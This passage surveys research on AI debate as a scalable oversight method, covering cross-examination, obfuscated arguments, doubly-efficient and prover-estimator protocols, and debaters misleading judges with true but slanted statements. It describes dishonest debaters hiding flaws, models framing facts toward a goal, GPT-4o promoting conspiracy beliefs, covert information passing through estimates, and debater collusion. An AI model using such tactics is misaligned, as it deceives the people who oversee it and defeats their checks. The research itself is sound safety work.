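The first two columns of percentages are comparable because in both the judge chose among all ten digits. Debate improved accuracy by 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 points with six. Fixing the claims in advance added another 25.5 and 14.5 points. Part of this second gain came from the judge having to compare only the two digits the debaters had named, which is an easier task. But the liar still did much worse when it had to commit to one false digit, even though it could pick whichever of the nine worked best.

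### Debates between people

A liar can hide a change in its story more easily when it argues in words, as Barnes and colleagues found when they tried debate with people as debaters and judges. Their questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. In each debate, one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

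Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or raised new ones. The team therefore introduced rounds like those in the prime-number example. Each debater supported its position with two to four short claims, and the other side objected. The next round dealt with one disputed objection, and the last round decided the whole debate.

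Dishonest debaters then turned to ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this does not cause a spill, because the air no longer displaces any. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the total does not increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. An opponent limited to 250 characters could seldom explain the trick to the judge.

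### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no record of anything said since, and quote its answers to the judge.

In the prime-number debate, suppose the proposer says that there are 3 primes up to 5 and 2 "between 5 and 10". If the critic attacks the second claim, the proposer can say that "between" includes 5, which makes 5 and 7 the two primes. If the critic objects that this counts 5 twice, the proposer can say that "between" excludes 5. With cross-examination, the critic can first ask a copy of the proposer which meaning it intends. If the copy excludes 5, the second claim is false. If it includes 5, the two ranges overlap, so their counts do not add up to the total. If different copies give different answers, the critic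 can show the judge the contradiction. A dishonest debater must therefore settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself.

In theory, the repair also extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, because the copies' answers fix the details of things too large to describe within the debate. NEXP includes questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long, too long for anyone to read in full.

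Even under cross-examination, a debater might find ways to be evasive. It also has a reason to be unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with copies of itself, and Barnes and colleagues suspect that the resulting game has no equilibrium. Their judges assumed that one debater was perfectly honest, so a single proven lie could decide the debate. But early in training neither debater may be honest, and a judge that favours only perfect honesty gives a debater little reason to become slightly more honest. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict also leaves open which true claims the judge hears and how debaters frame them.

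Cross-examination makes the proposer commit to an argument so that the critic can attack any flaws in it, which assumes that the critic can find them.

### When the critic cannot find the flaw

Elizabeth Barnes once took both sides in a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She believed that it does, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. Arguing the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to claim that one pipe squirts further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but when she argued the honest side she could not say where the flaw was. The rules counted an argument as correct unless the opponent had exposed a flaw in it.

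In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often deliberately create what they called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but it has many steps, only a few are wrong, and neither debater knows which.

An example with prime numbers illustrates the problem. A proposer claims that a certain 617-digit number is prime, but someone made it by multiplying two large primes, which they kept secret. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, so the critic knows that the claim is false. The proposer argues that the number has no factor below some point X and none above it, choosing X so that neither debater can tell which half of the argument is wrong.

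The critic must now attack one of the two. If it could always choose correctly, it could factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, so it has to guess. After ten rounds, a guessing critic is still on the right track in only one debate out of 1,024, and narrowing the full range to a single number takes about a thousand rounds. A critic with unlimited computing power would win every time under the same rules.

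A proposer can use the same method on other subjects. To defend a false claim F, it picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. The proposer then splits each assertion again in a similar way, which leaves one wrong claim out of four, then one out of eight. After ten rounds, 1,023 of the 1,024 claims are true. The proposer can't identify the false one either, so cross-examining its copies doesn't expose it.

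### What the judge sees

Imagine an argument with 1,000 steps that fails if any one of them is wrong. The judge has time to check ten, chosen at random.

| | Honest proposer, dishonest critic | Dishonest proposer, honest critic |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | True | False |
| Wrong steps | 0 | 1 |
| The critic's objection | There is an error, but I can't find it | There is an error, but I can't find it |
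| Chance that ten checks find no error | 100% | 99% |

Suppose a judge initially thinks a 1,000-step argument is as likely to contain a flaw as not. If the judge checks ten steps and finds no error, the estimated chance of a flaw should fall only from 50% to 49.7%. Lowering it to 5% would require checking about 947 steps, and a judge with time to do that would have little need for a debate.

No simple rule for the verdict solves this problem. If a critic loses whenever it fails to identify the error, training rewards proposers for building obfuscated arguments. If a critic wins just by claiming that there is an error, training rewards critics for claiming one every time, and no long argument can succeed, even a sound one. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), earlier protocols follow the first rule, and a dishonest debater can force a draw with an obfuscated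 argument.

The judge could do better if obfuscated arguments looked different from honest ones, as they do in the example of the 617-digit number. The critic can explain that its failure to find a factor proves little because factoring is hard, while the proof that the quick test works is short enough to check. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano doubt this particular example would defeat a debate.

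The researchers found no such difference in the physics debates. An honest expert who relies on intuition must also construct a separate argument for a layperson, so a mismatch between an argument and the way its author reached the conclusion is not a reliable sign of dishonesty. Neither is a long argument in which every step has to hold, because the honest arguments were often like that too. One of them already had about 30 claims when the researchers had written out less than half of it. Among the claims that the judge would have had to settle, the widest disagreement was between a debater who was almost 100% sure and one who was 96% sure, a difference that few judges can detect.

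Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. But the questions came from a single field, and the team had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. The technique was less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater had easier ways to cause confusion. The study shows that skilled people can produce such arguments on purpose, but not how often AI debaters would learn to do so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the way the problem emerged in these debates suggests that training may lead debaters to use obfuscated arguments in some settings. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists obfuscated arguments among the unsolved problems of debate.

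### How much of the theorem remains

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources. In complexity theory, this shrinks the set of questions debate can settle from PSPACE or NEXP to a class called MA. For questions in MA, a single system can write out a complete proof, and an efficient judge can verify it using random checks. MA is close to NP, the class that a judge could already handle without a critic.

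The loss matters most for knowledge that a model picked up from its training data and cannot easily put into words. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, describes a debate meant to reach such knowledge. Suppose a model can solve a problem in 1,000 steps that only another model can follow, and explaining each step to a person takes another 1,000, so a full explanation takes a million. In a debate, the proposer would write out its own 1,000 steps and explain only the one that the critic disputes, for a total of 2,000. But a dishonest proposer can choose steps that neither model can judge. The critic then has to go through all the explanations to find the false one, so the debate no longer saves any steps.

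Not every long argument has this weakness. Barnes and Christiano made an exception for arguments that stay correct unless many of their steps are wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A proposer wants to show that most of the correct papers in a field support some assumption, and claims that two thirds of all the papers are correct and support it. If in fact no majority does, the proposer must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers it relies on. A critic that checks ten of them at random has about a 94% chance of finding a false description. But if the proposer relies on 50 papers out of 99, one false description is enough to overturn the majority, and the critic may have to check all 50.

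Li and colleagues also prove a limit on any protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. For problems that debaters break down in this way, the work needed to find a flaw must grow with the argument's sensitivity to single errors. Their own protocol therefore makes a proposer lose if the critic shows that the proposer's argument is too fragile, even when the conclusion is true.

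## Protocols designed so that an honest debater can win at reasonable cost

The 2018 theorem assumes that an honest debater has unlimited computing power, and debaters without it lose to obfuscated arguments. Since 2023, theorists have looked for rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can still win. The rules they have found work only if the proposer can write the argument out in full or the argument still holds despite a few mistakes.

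### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024; first circulated in 2023) presents protocols meant to be efficient for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater should need little more computation than solving the problem alone would take, and the number of human judgements should stay the same however long the solution is. The dishonest debater may use unlimited computation.

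The motivating example is an AI system that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage matters. But no developer can pay lawyers to read every draft the model produces in training.

The parties start with a question and an agreed procedure for answering it, which may call for human judgement at any step. The debate then has three moves:

1. The proposer carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step.
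2. The critic names one step that it says is wrong, and the earlier results on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only that step and those results. If the step is right, the proposer wins. If not, the critic wins.

An honest critic repeats the procedure and stops at the first discrepancy, which takes about as much work as the proposer has already done. A dishonest proposer cannot hide an error, because each step is small enough for a person, and therefore the critic, to check. Under these rules, a proposer that falsely claims the 617-digit number is prime could not simply assert that it has no factor below some point. The proposer would have to write out every division, which no computer could finish.

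If the procedure has *T* steps, the debaters' work grows roughly in proportion to *T*, while the amount the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of *T*, mainly because the step numbers get longer. The number of human judgements stays the same.

Complexity theorists already knew ways for a single untrusted system to convince a weak judge of very complicated claims. Those methods require an exact description of the computation, and the main theorems behind them fail when the computation uses a "black box", which produces answers by a process nobody can inspect. Human judgement is such a black box. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras showed that competition between two debaters makes efficient checking possible even when the computation uses a black box.

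### When people disagree about a step

People often give different answers to the same question, so the 2024 paper also covers procedures in which human answers are partly random. Suppose a researcher wants a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn, excluding any study with a clear methodological flaw. The proposer excludes one study and estimates that 75% of people would agree that it has such a flaw. The critic can accept this estimate or stop the debate to challenge it. If the critic challenges it, the judge asks a sample of people whether the study has such a flaw, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

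If the debate goes on, the next step needs a definite yes or no, drawn with a 75% chance of yes. To stop a dishonest proposer from picking the convenient answer, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43. The answer is yes if the result is 0.75 or less. If either debater's number is random, the result is random too, so the other debater can't control it.

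Small misestimates could still add up over thousands of steps, so the theorem applies only to procedures that are not too sensitive to them. If every human answer becomes at most 1% more or less likely, the final answer must become at most *K*% more or less likely, for some modest number *K*. Averaging answers over a population easily meets this condition, but checking whether an odd or even number of people said yes does not, because one changed answer reverses the result.

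The number of human judgements grows with *K*², and even a constant number can be large. With the constants in the published proof and *K* = 1, settling a dispute over a single human judgement would take about 20 million answers, enough to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, and the same researchers used different ones when they checked the theorem with proof-verification software. The theorem describes how the number of judgements grows, but a developer would have to find the actual number by experiment. It also guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning one debate, although repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that chance.

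The proposer may invent the procedure itself, provided that it also justifies the procedure in a form people could check. It must still write out a complete argument that people could verify if they had enough time, which is a demanding requirement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their later work on obfuscation that a coder would have to document how and why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The debaters must also predict accurately how people would judge each step. After training, they continue to debate without human judges, and the developer trusts the proposer's answer unless the critic objects.

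### Giving odds instead of naming the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, returns to splitting a claim into sub-claims. The critic no longer has to say which sub-claim is false. It estimates how likely each one is to be true, and the proposer then decides which one to pursue. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question. The critic gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no with that probability, and the proposer earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
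2. The proposer says whether the critic's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true together. These may imply a different probability for the original claim. If so, the proposer gains the difference if it predicted the direction correctly, and loses it otherwise.
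4. The proposer picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for that one.
5. After a fixed number of splits, a person judges the last sub-claim. The proposer gains or loses the difference between the person's answer and the critic's probability.

The critic's score is always the negative of the proposer's, so the game is zero-sum. The stakes rise each round and are highest at the end, when a person gives the answer.

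Suppose the proposer makes an obfuscated argument: it answers yes and supports this with ten sub-claims that must all be true, but one is false and neither debater knows which. The critic answers no and says that exactly one sub-claim is false, so each has a 90% chance of being true. If it had to name the false one, it would be wrong nine times out of ten. The proposer gets no reward in step 1, because its answer doesn't match the draw, and none in step 3, because the critic's estimates agree with each other. It then picks a sub-claim and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the person finds that the sub-claim is true, and the proposer gains 0.1. The tenth time it loses 0.9. On average it gains nothing, but it would have received the opening reward for a true answer.

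The proposer could do better only if it had some idea where the error was, but then a critic of similar ability could find this out too, for instance by questioning copies of the proposer. The general proof relies on the same idea. It starts with a critic that considers every combination of answers equally likely, and looks for any way to use the proposer's behaviour to distinguish the critic's estimates from the truth. It then shifts the estimates to remove that difference, and repeats. The process has to stop after a limited number of corrections, so the finished critic needs only moderately more computation than the proposer. No one could build a critic this way, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough critic exists, but it would have to be found through training.

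The example shows two weaknesses in the guarantee. First, it holds only on average. The dishonest proposer made a small gain on nine questions out of ten, so the score for a single question is poor evidence about that question. Second, the critic's strategy depends on the proposer's. If the proposer learned to recognise which sub-claims tend to be false, flat estimates of 90% would start to lose points, and the critic would need new ones. Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader, here the proposer, commits to a strategy expecting the follower to give its best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the proposer during training, so that the proposer always learns from debates against a critic that has adapted to its current strategy.

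The critic's work also rises steeply with the number of sub-claims in each split, because the critic has to consider every combination of true and false. If that number is *q*, the bound in the theorem contains the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), which is 128 for two sub-claims and about 11 billion for ten.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

An honest proposer also needs protection. Suppose that all ten sub-claims are true. A dishonest critic can still say what the honest one said before, that the answer is no, that one of the ten is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. The proposer loses the opening reward and recovers only 0.1 at the end. If each sub-claim splits into ten more, the critic can deny the true conclusion and lose only 0.01, because it can rate each of the hundred smaller claims at 99%, which is almost right.

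To prevent this, the protocol requires arguments to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever the answer to each sub-claim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong, however the errors are related. When ten sub-claims must all be true, *ρ* is 10, because a 10% doubt about each can make the conclusion certain to be false. For the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, *ρ* is 4. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so a critic can be certain that the claim is false only if its doubts about those studies average at least 25%. An honest proposer then picks the study that the critic doubts most and gains at least 0.25.

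The developer chooses *ρ* in advance, and the stakes rise by that factor in every round. An honest proposer with a *ρ*-stable argument always recovers more than it lost in earlier rounds, because the critic eventually has to contradict either its own earlier estimate or the person's answer. If the developer had set *ρ* at 2 for the argument with a hundred small claims, the opening reward would have been 0.125. The critic would have avoided losing that amount by denying the truth, and would later have lost only 0.01.

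An honest proposer can count on an average score of 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of splits. A proposer that is right a fraction *p* of the time averages at most *p* times this score, plus a margin that the critic can shrink by computing more. With *ρ* = 4 and three splits, the difference in average score between always and never telling the truth is about 1/256. With *ρ* = 10 it is about 1/10,000, which would be hard to detect amid the random variation in training.

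The proposer needs to find only one stable argument for its answer. If every argument it can find is fragile, it loses despite being right, because the protocol cannot distinguish a fragile sound argument from a fragile unsound one. The protection against false answers doesn't depend on stability, so a developer who misjudges how stable the arguments are will reject correct answers rather than accept false ones. A programmer can make an argument more stable by adding overlapping tests, so that it holds even if some of them prove little. Mathematical proofs are fragile because every step must hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might write proofs in a form that software can verify, and debate only claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

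The main theorem in the first version of this work contained an error. Stability was defined using the probability that a sub-claim is true given the answers to other sub-claims, but the proof needed each sub-claim's overall probability of being true. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and are among the co-authors of the July 2026 version.

### Checking a random part of the argument

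In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that covers the same class of problems:

1. The proposer gives an answer, splits the claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, must lead from these to its answer, or it loses.
2. The critic calculates how sensitive the result is to errors. If the sensitivity is above a limit *ρ* set in advance, the proposer loses.
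3. Otherwise the critic draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities taken from the same calculation, and the debate moves on to that sub-claim.
4. After *d* splits, a person judges the sub-claim they have reached. The proposer wins if the person agrees with it.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the theory of how many queries a computation must make. The critic gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors that could change the result has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. It equals the *ρ* of prover-estimator debate.

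In the earlier example of a majority vote among papers, suppose the proposer claims the support of 66 papers out of 99. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers can be in support, so at least 17 of the 66 descriptions must be false. Giving each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 therefore gives any 17 of them a combined weight of 1, and all 66 a weight of 66/17, or about 3.9. If the critic draws one of the 66 at random, it has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a false description. As the number of papers grows, if the proposer still claims two thirds of them, this chance approaches 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4, the figure in the earlier example.

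| Papers claimed in support, out of 99 | False descriptions needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity | Chance that one random check finds a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

With a limit of 4, the proposer needs at least 66 supporting papers to avoid losing immediately. An honest proposer with only 50 papers can still win by finding a different, more robust argument for the same conclusion.

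If the proposer's answer is false, each random draw has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of leading to another false answer, whatever the proposer does. Over *d* splits, the chance of ending at a false claim that a person can recognise is at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. With *ρ* = 4 and three splits, that is 1 in 64, so a liar could escape detection in 63 runs out of 64, but about 190 runs would catch it with 95% probability. By comparison, three splits into 99 parts produce 970,299 small claims. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same question with one human judgement, but only after the debaters worked through the whole tree.

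No protocol of the same kind can improve much on this, because of a limit that Li and colleagues proved. They consider a judge that sees the whole tree of sub-claims, has the help of an honest critic and can ask people *m* questions. They prove that, for some unsound argument that looks the same as a sound one, the judge's probabilities of accepting the two differ by at most *m*/*ρ*ᵈ. However the judge distributes its questions, hardly any of them go to some set of errors that would change the conclusion. For *ρ* = 4 and three splits, the judge needs at least 58 human answers to be right 95% of the time.

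The proof assumes that all the small claims are different questions and that the only way to learn a human judgement is to ask for it. *How to Avoid Debate (2026)*, by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, studies protocols in which a single system convinces the judge without an opponent. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work if the conclusion would hold despite errors in a small fraction of the human answers, or if the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. People's opinions are unlikely to follow such a pattern. But an argument that holds despite a few scattered errors may not need a critic, since the judge can check a random part of it.

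### A strategy that works against any opponent

In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the opponent does. A proposer with a true answer and a sturdy argument always wins, however the critic behaves. A critic facing a false answer has the same chance of catching it against any proposer, without needing to know which sub-claims are false. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average.

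When each debater's best strategy depends on the other's, the debaters may go round in cycles during training, as Irving and colleagues warned in 2018. But a debater with a dominant strategy can learn the right behaviour even from a weak or erratic opponent. Li and colleagues expect training with dominant strategies to be much more stable and tractable, but their paper is theoretical and reports no training runs.

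In exchange, the critic gives up most of its role as an advocate. It performs a calculation and makes a random draw instead of attacking the claim it thinks weakest. An ordinary program could do this for a simple rule such as a majority vote, so the judge no longer depends on the critic's skill in finding flaws. The reward for honesty is still small in any one debate. In the example with *ρ* = 4 and three splits, a false answer that a liar defends as well as possible could win 63 times out of 64, while a true one wins every time.

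### How little a judge has to read

Human time is one of the most expensive parts of a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured it by the number of bits (binary digits) a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. They call the smallest sufficient number the problem's debate query complexity.

One protocol represents the computation behind an answer as a network of logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names one gate whose output it says is wrong. The judge reads only that gate's number, its two inputs and its output. If there are 1,024 gates, the number takes 10 bits, so the judge reads 13 bits in all, and a billion gates would raise the total only to 33.

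No protocol can do much better, because when the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits, where *n* is the length of the question. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most three bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that debate can settle a problem by having the judge read a number of bits proportional to log₂(*n*) exactly when the problem belongs to a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE, the class in the 2018 theorem. So in principle, the judge needs to read very little to settle any problem that debate can settle at all.

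They conclude that the judge needs to read only around 20 bits for a million-bit question, however complex the problem is. Twenty is the theoretical minimum, and the theorem allows any fixed multiple of it. If checking the debate takes a circuit whose number of gates is the square of the question's length, their method needs about 43 bits. That is still very little to read, but the measure doesn't include how hard the judging is. A single bit might record whether a study has a serious flaw, which an expert might need a day to decide. The results also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they don't show that a judge can read this little when debaters are too weak to find each other's mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that problem open, along with how much a judge must read when the question depends on human values.

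### Where the proofs rely on the judge and on training

All these protocols reduce a large question to small ones that a person answers, and the proofs assume those answers are correct. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest proposer never loses, so a single loss in 190 runs shows that the proposer is lying. If people misjudged 1% of the small claims at random, an honest proposer would lose at least one of the 190 runs about 85% of the time. The judge would then have to distinguish an honest proposer's 1% loss rate from a liar's rate of at least 2.5%, which would take many more runs.

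Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because more runs don't average them out. A proposer trained to win may learn which kinds of sub-claim people tend to get wrong and build its arguments from those. The critic can choose only from the sub-claims the proposer supplies. Doubly-efficient debate allows for disagreement among people, but it still defines the correct answer as whatever their answers lead to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the human answers to some questions are simply wrong.

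People also have to approve how a claim is split into sub-claims. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on the splitting rule beforehand and can easily see that the sub-claims settle the claim. In their example, an assumption counts as justified if most of the correct papers support it. If journals in that field rarely publish negative results, a debate could reach a false conclusion even with a perfect count of the papers.

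In doubly-efficient debate, the proposer's probability estimates only have to be close to the truth. Holland and colleagues show that a proposer can adjust these estimates slightly to pass on unrelated information and still win as often as it needs to. The amount it can pass on grows with the number of rounds.

Finally, the theorems apply to debaters that have reached an equilibrium or already follow the honest strategy, and don't show whether training will produce such debaters. The theorem for prover-estimator debate does specify how close to equilibrium training must come. With *ρ* = 4 and three splits, as before, guaranteeing that the proposer answers more than 95% of questions correctly requires that neither debater can improve its average score by more than about 0.00004, on a scale from −1 to 1. The proposer must also have a stable argument, made of sub-claims it can answer correctly,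 for all but about 0.004% of the questions.

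## How debaters can mislead about the whole without a false statement

The protocols described so far mainly protect the judge against false claims. A debater can also mislead with true claims by choosing which ones to make, how to order them and how to word them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a paper on language models' indifference to truth, uses the term "paltering" for literally true statements intended to mislead.

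Language models slant how they present facts when they have a goal. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave twelve models six facts about a decision, three for and three against, and asked for a short summary. In one condition, the instructions added an institution's goal, such as getting more people to invest. The models still included almost 99% of the facts on each side, but the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the unfavourable one rose by about 11 percentage points on average. The wording also shifted towards the goal, for example by describing a maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900". The overall shift was about as large as if one mention in five had gone from neutral to favourable. Six facts fit easily into a summary, so the models had little need to leave any out, but in a debate with a word limit they would have to omit some.

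In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief still rose by 4.55 points. An automated fact-check still rated 5.9% of the model's claims in that condition false, so true statements may not account for the whole rise.

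Only one AI system spoke in each of these experiments, and an opponent might have corrected the misleading impression. In another of Costello and colleagues' studies, an AI used a second conversation to rebut the false claims from the first, and belief fell below its starting level. But a debater answering a claim that is true but misleading can't point to a falsehood, so it has to supply the missing information.

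### A debate in which nobody can lie

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of this situation, which they call feature debate. It extends the 2018 pixel experiment to other questions:

1. A world is a list of features, each a number from 0 to 1. Both debaters see the whole list. The judge knows only how likely each possible world is.
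2. The question asks for a number *f* between 0 and 1 that depends on the features, such as the probability that a supplier will deliver on time.
3. The debaters state their answers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, at the same moment.
4. They take turns revealing one feature each. After *N* rounds, the judge has seen 2*N* features.
5. The judge averages *f* over all the worlds that fit what she has seen. If this estimate is *e*, debater 1 scores |*e* − *a*₂| − |*e* − *a*₁|, and debater 2 scores the negative of that.

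The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate therefore wins. Kovařík and Carey leave out false claims about features, because an opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores that a debater chose it. The trusting judge in the roof case made the same mistake.

A debate is called truth-promoting if the debaters' best play always leads to the true answer. A debate is sure to be truth-promoting when the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With even one more feature, the debate can end in the largest possible error.

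Suppose a machine is safe only if all eleven of its parts are sound, and all eleven are. The judge initially thinks each part is as likely to be faulty as sound. In a debate of five rounds, the honest debater shows the judge five sound parts, while its opponent reveals the colour of the paint and other irrelevant facts. Six parts remain unseen, so the judge puts the chance that the machine is safe at 1 in 64. Ten rounds would raise it only to 1 in 2. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

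A dishonest debater can also use up the available time. It might reveal that a supplier's main machine broke down last week, which is true and makes late delivery look almost certain. The honest debater must then use a turn to explain that a spare has been running ever since. This only returns the judge to her earlier estimate, and leaves one fewer turn for everything else. If the explanation requires several facts, answering a single objection takes several turns.

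For some questions, each new fact reverses the judge's view, as in the 2018 debate about Alaska and Bali, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey infer that if swapping the speaking order makes a large difference, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. Suppose the judge's estimate would end at 0.3 if one debater spoke last and at 0.7 if the other did. Whatever the truth is, at least one of these estimates is wrong by 0.2 or more.

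### Many small reasons against a few striking ones

A debate can fail without showing this warning sign. In one version of the model, the features are independent pieces of evidence for or against a claim, and their weights add up:

log-odds after the debate = log-odds before it + weights shown in favour − weights shown against.

Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so this example uses odds. Suppose a company asks whether a supplier will deliver on time, and the judge starts at even odds. Twenty former customers report prompt delivery, and each report multiplies the odds of on-time delivery by 1.5. The supplier has also had a strike, a warehouse fire and a lawsuit, each of which divides the odds by 4. Taken together, the evidence gives odds of 1.5²⁰ ÷ 4³, or about 52 to 1, so the correct answer is a 98% probability of on-time delivery.

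In each round, each debater reveals its strongest remaining piece of evidence. After three rounds, the supplier's critic has used up its evidence and falls back on irrelevant facts.

| Rounds | Customer reports shown | Striking facts shown | Judge's probability of prompt delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5% |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 15% |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 47% |
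| 15 | 15 | 3 | 87% |
| 20 | 20 | 3 | 98% |

The judge makes no mistake about any single fact, and neither debater could argue better. But a three-round debate leaves her at 5% and misleads her more than one round would have. Swapping the order of the debaters wouldn't reveal the problem, because the weights are added together and the order doesn't change their sum.

The debaters' answers also become less accurate. In a three-round debate, a debater that truthfully answers 98% against an opponent that answers 5% scores −0.93. Both debaters score best by giving the answer the judge will end up believing, so training on these rewards would teach them both to say 5%.

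A judge could notice the danger if she allowed for how debaters select facts. If she knew that there were 23 relevant facts and that debaters show their strongest first, she would realise that each of the 17 unseen facts could favour the supplier by a factor of up to 1.5. Together they could raise her estimate from 5% to 98%, so the debate would have settled very little. Kovařík and Carey derive a bound of this kind, but a judge can use it only if she knows roughly how many relevant facts there are.

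Short debates work better when the importance of the features falls off quickly. In one variant, each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. The error after 16 rounds is then at most a sixteenth of the full range. The honest debater could also summarise the customer reports in a single claim, which its opponent could challenge. Kovařík and Carey think general claims like this are critical to the success of debate, but their model doesn't include them.

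### Which distortions an opponent has a reason to correct

The right of reply works best against a one-sided omission, such as a debater hiding the strike. It can still fail if the opponent lacks skill or space. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that when judges picked the wrong answer after a debate about a story, the most common cause was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations. In one debate about what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier, the honest debater kept repeating a quotation that didn't show who was speaking, and the judge could not tell which words were Paul's. Michael and colleagues attribute many of their judges' errors in consultancy to evidence that never came up.

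When a fact helps neither debater, both may leave it out. Suppose two debaters argue over which of two suppliers a company should choose, and both suppliers' delivery records come from the same unaudited database. A debater that was losing because of those records would have a reason to discredit them. But if the case is evenly balanced, the fact doesn't tip it, so neither debater gains by mentioning it. The company would still want to know, because it might check the records or postpone the order. Zero-sum rewards thus encourage debaters to reveal facts that would change the verdict, but not facts that should only change how the company acts on it. If the rewards aren't zero-sum, the debaters may even gain by keeping quiet about each other's weaknesses, which Kovařík and Carey treat as collusion.

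A debate can become disproportionate by narrowing to one detail. Recursive protocols narrow the debate on purpose, which is sound if the whole claim depends on the disputed step but misleading if the step is one consideration among many. In the supplier example, presenting three customer reports multiplies the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4. If the honest debater could use the same three turns to refute the lawsuit completely, that would remove the lawsuit's factor of 4, so even the honest side does better to argue only about the lawsuit. The judge then hears none of the twenty reports, and her estimate ends at 6%, compared with 5% if the honest debater had presented three of them.

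In such a debate, each side has a reason to answer the last point, but a side has a reason to return to the wider picture only if it expects to gain by doing so. If the judge weighs considerations by how long the debaters discuss them, even a side that would gain may prefer to keep arguing about a detail on which it is winning. A debater who says "this matters little" also has to spend turns showing what matters more.

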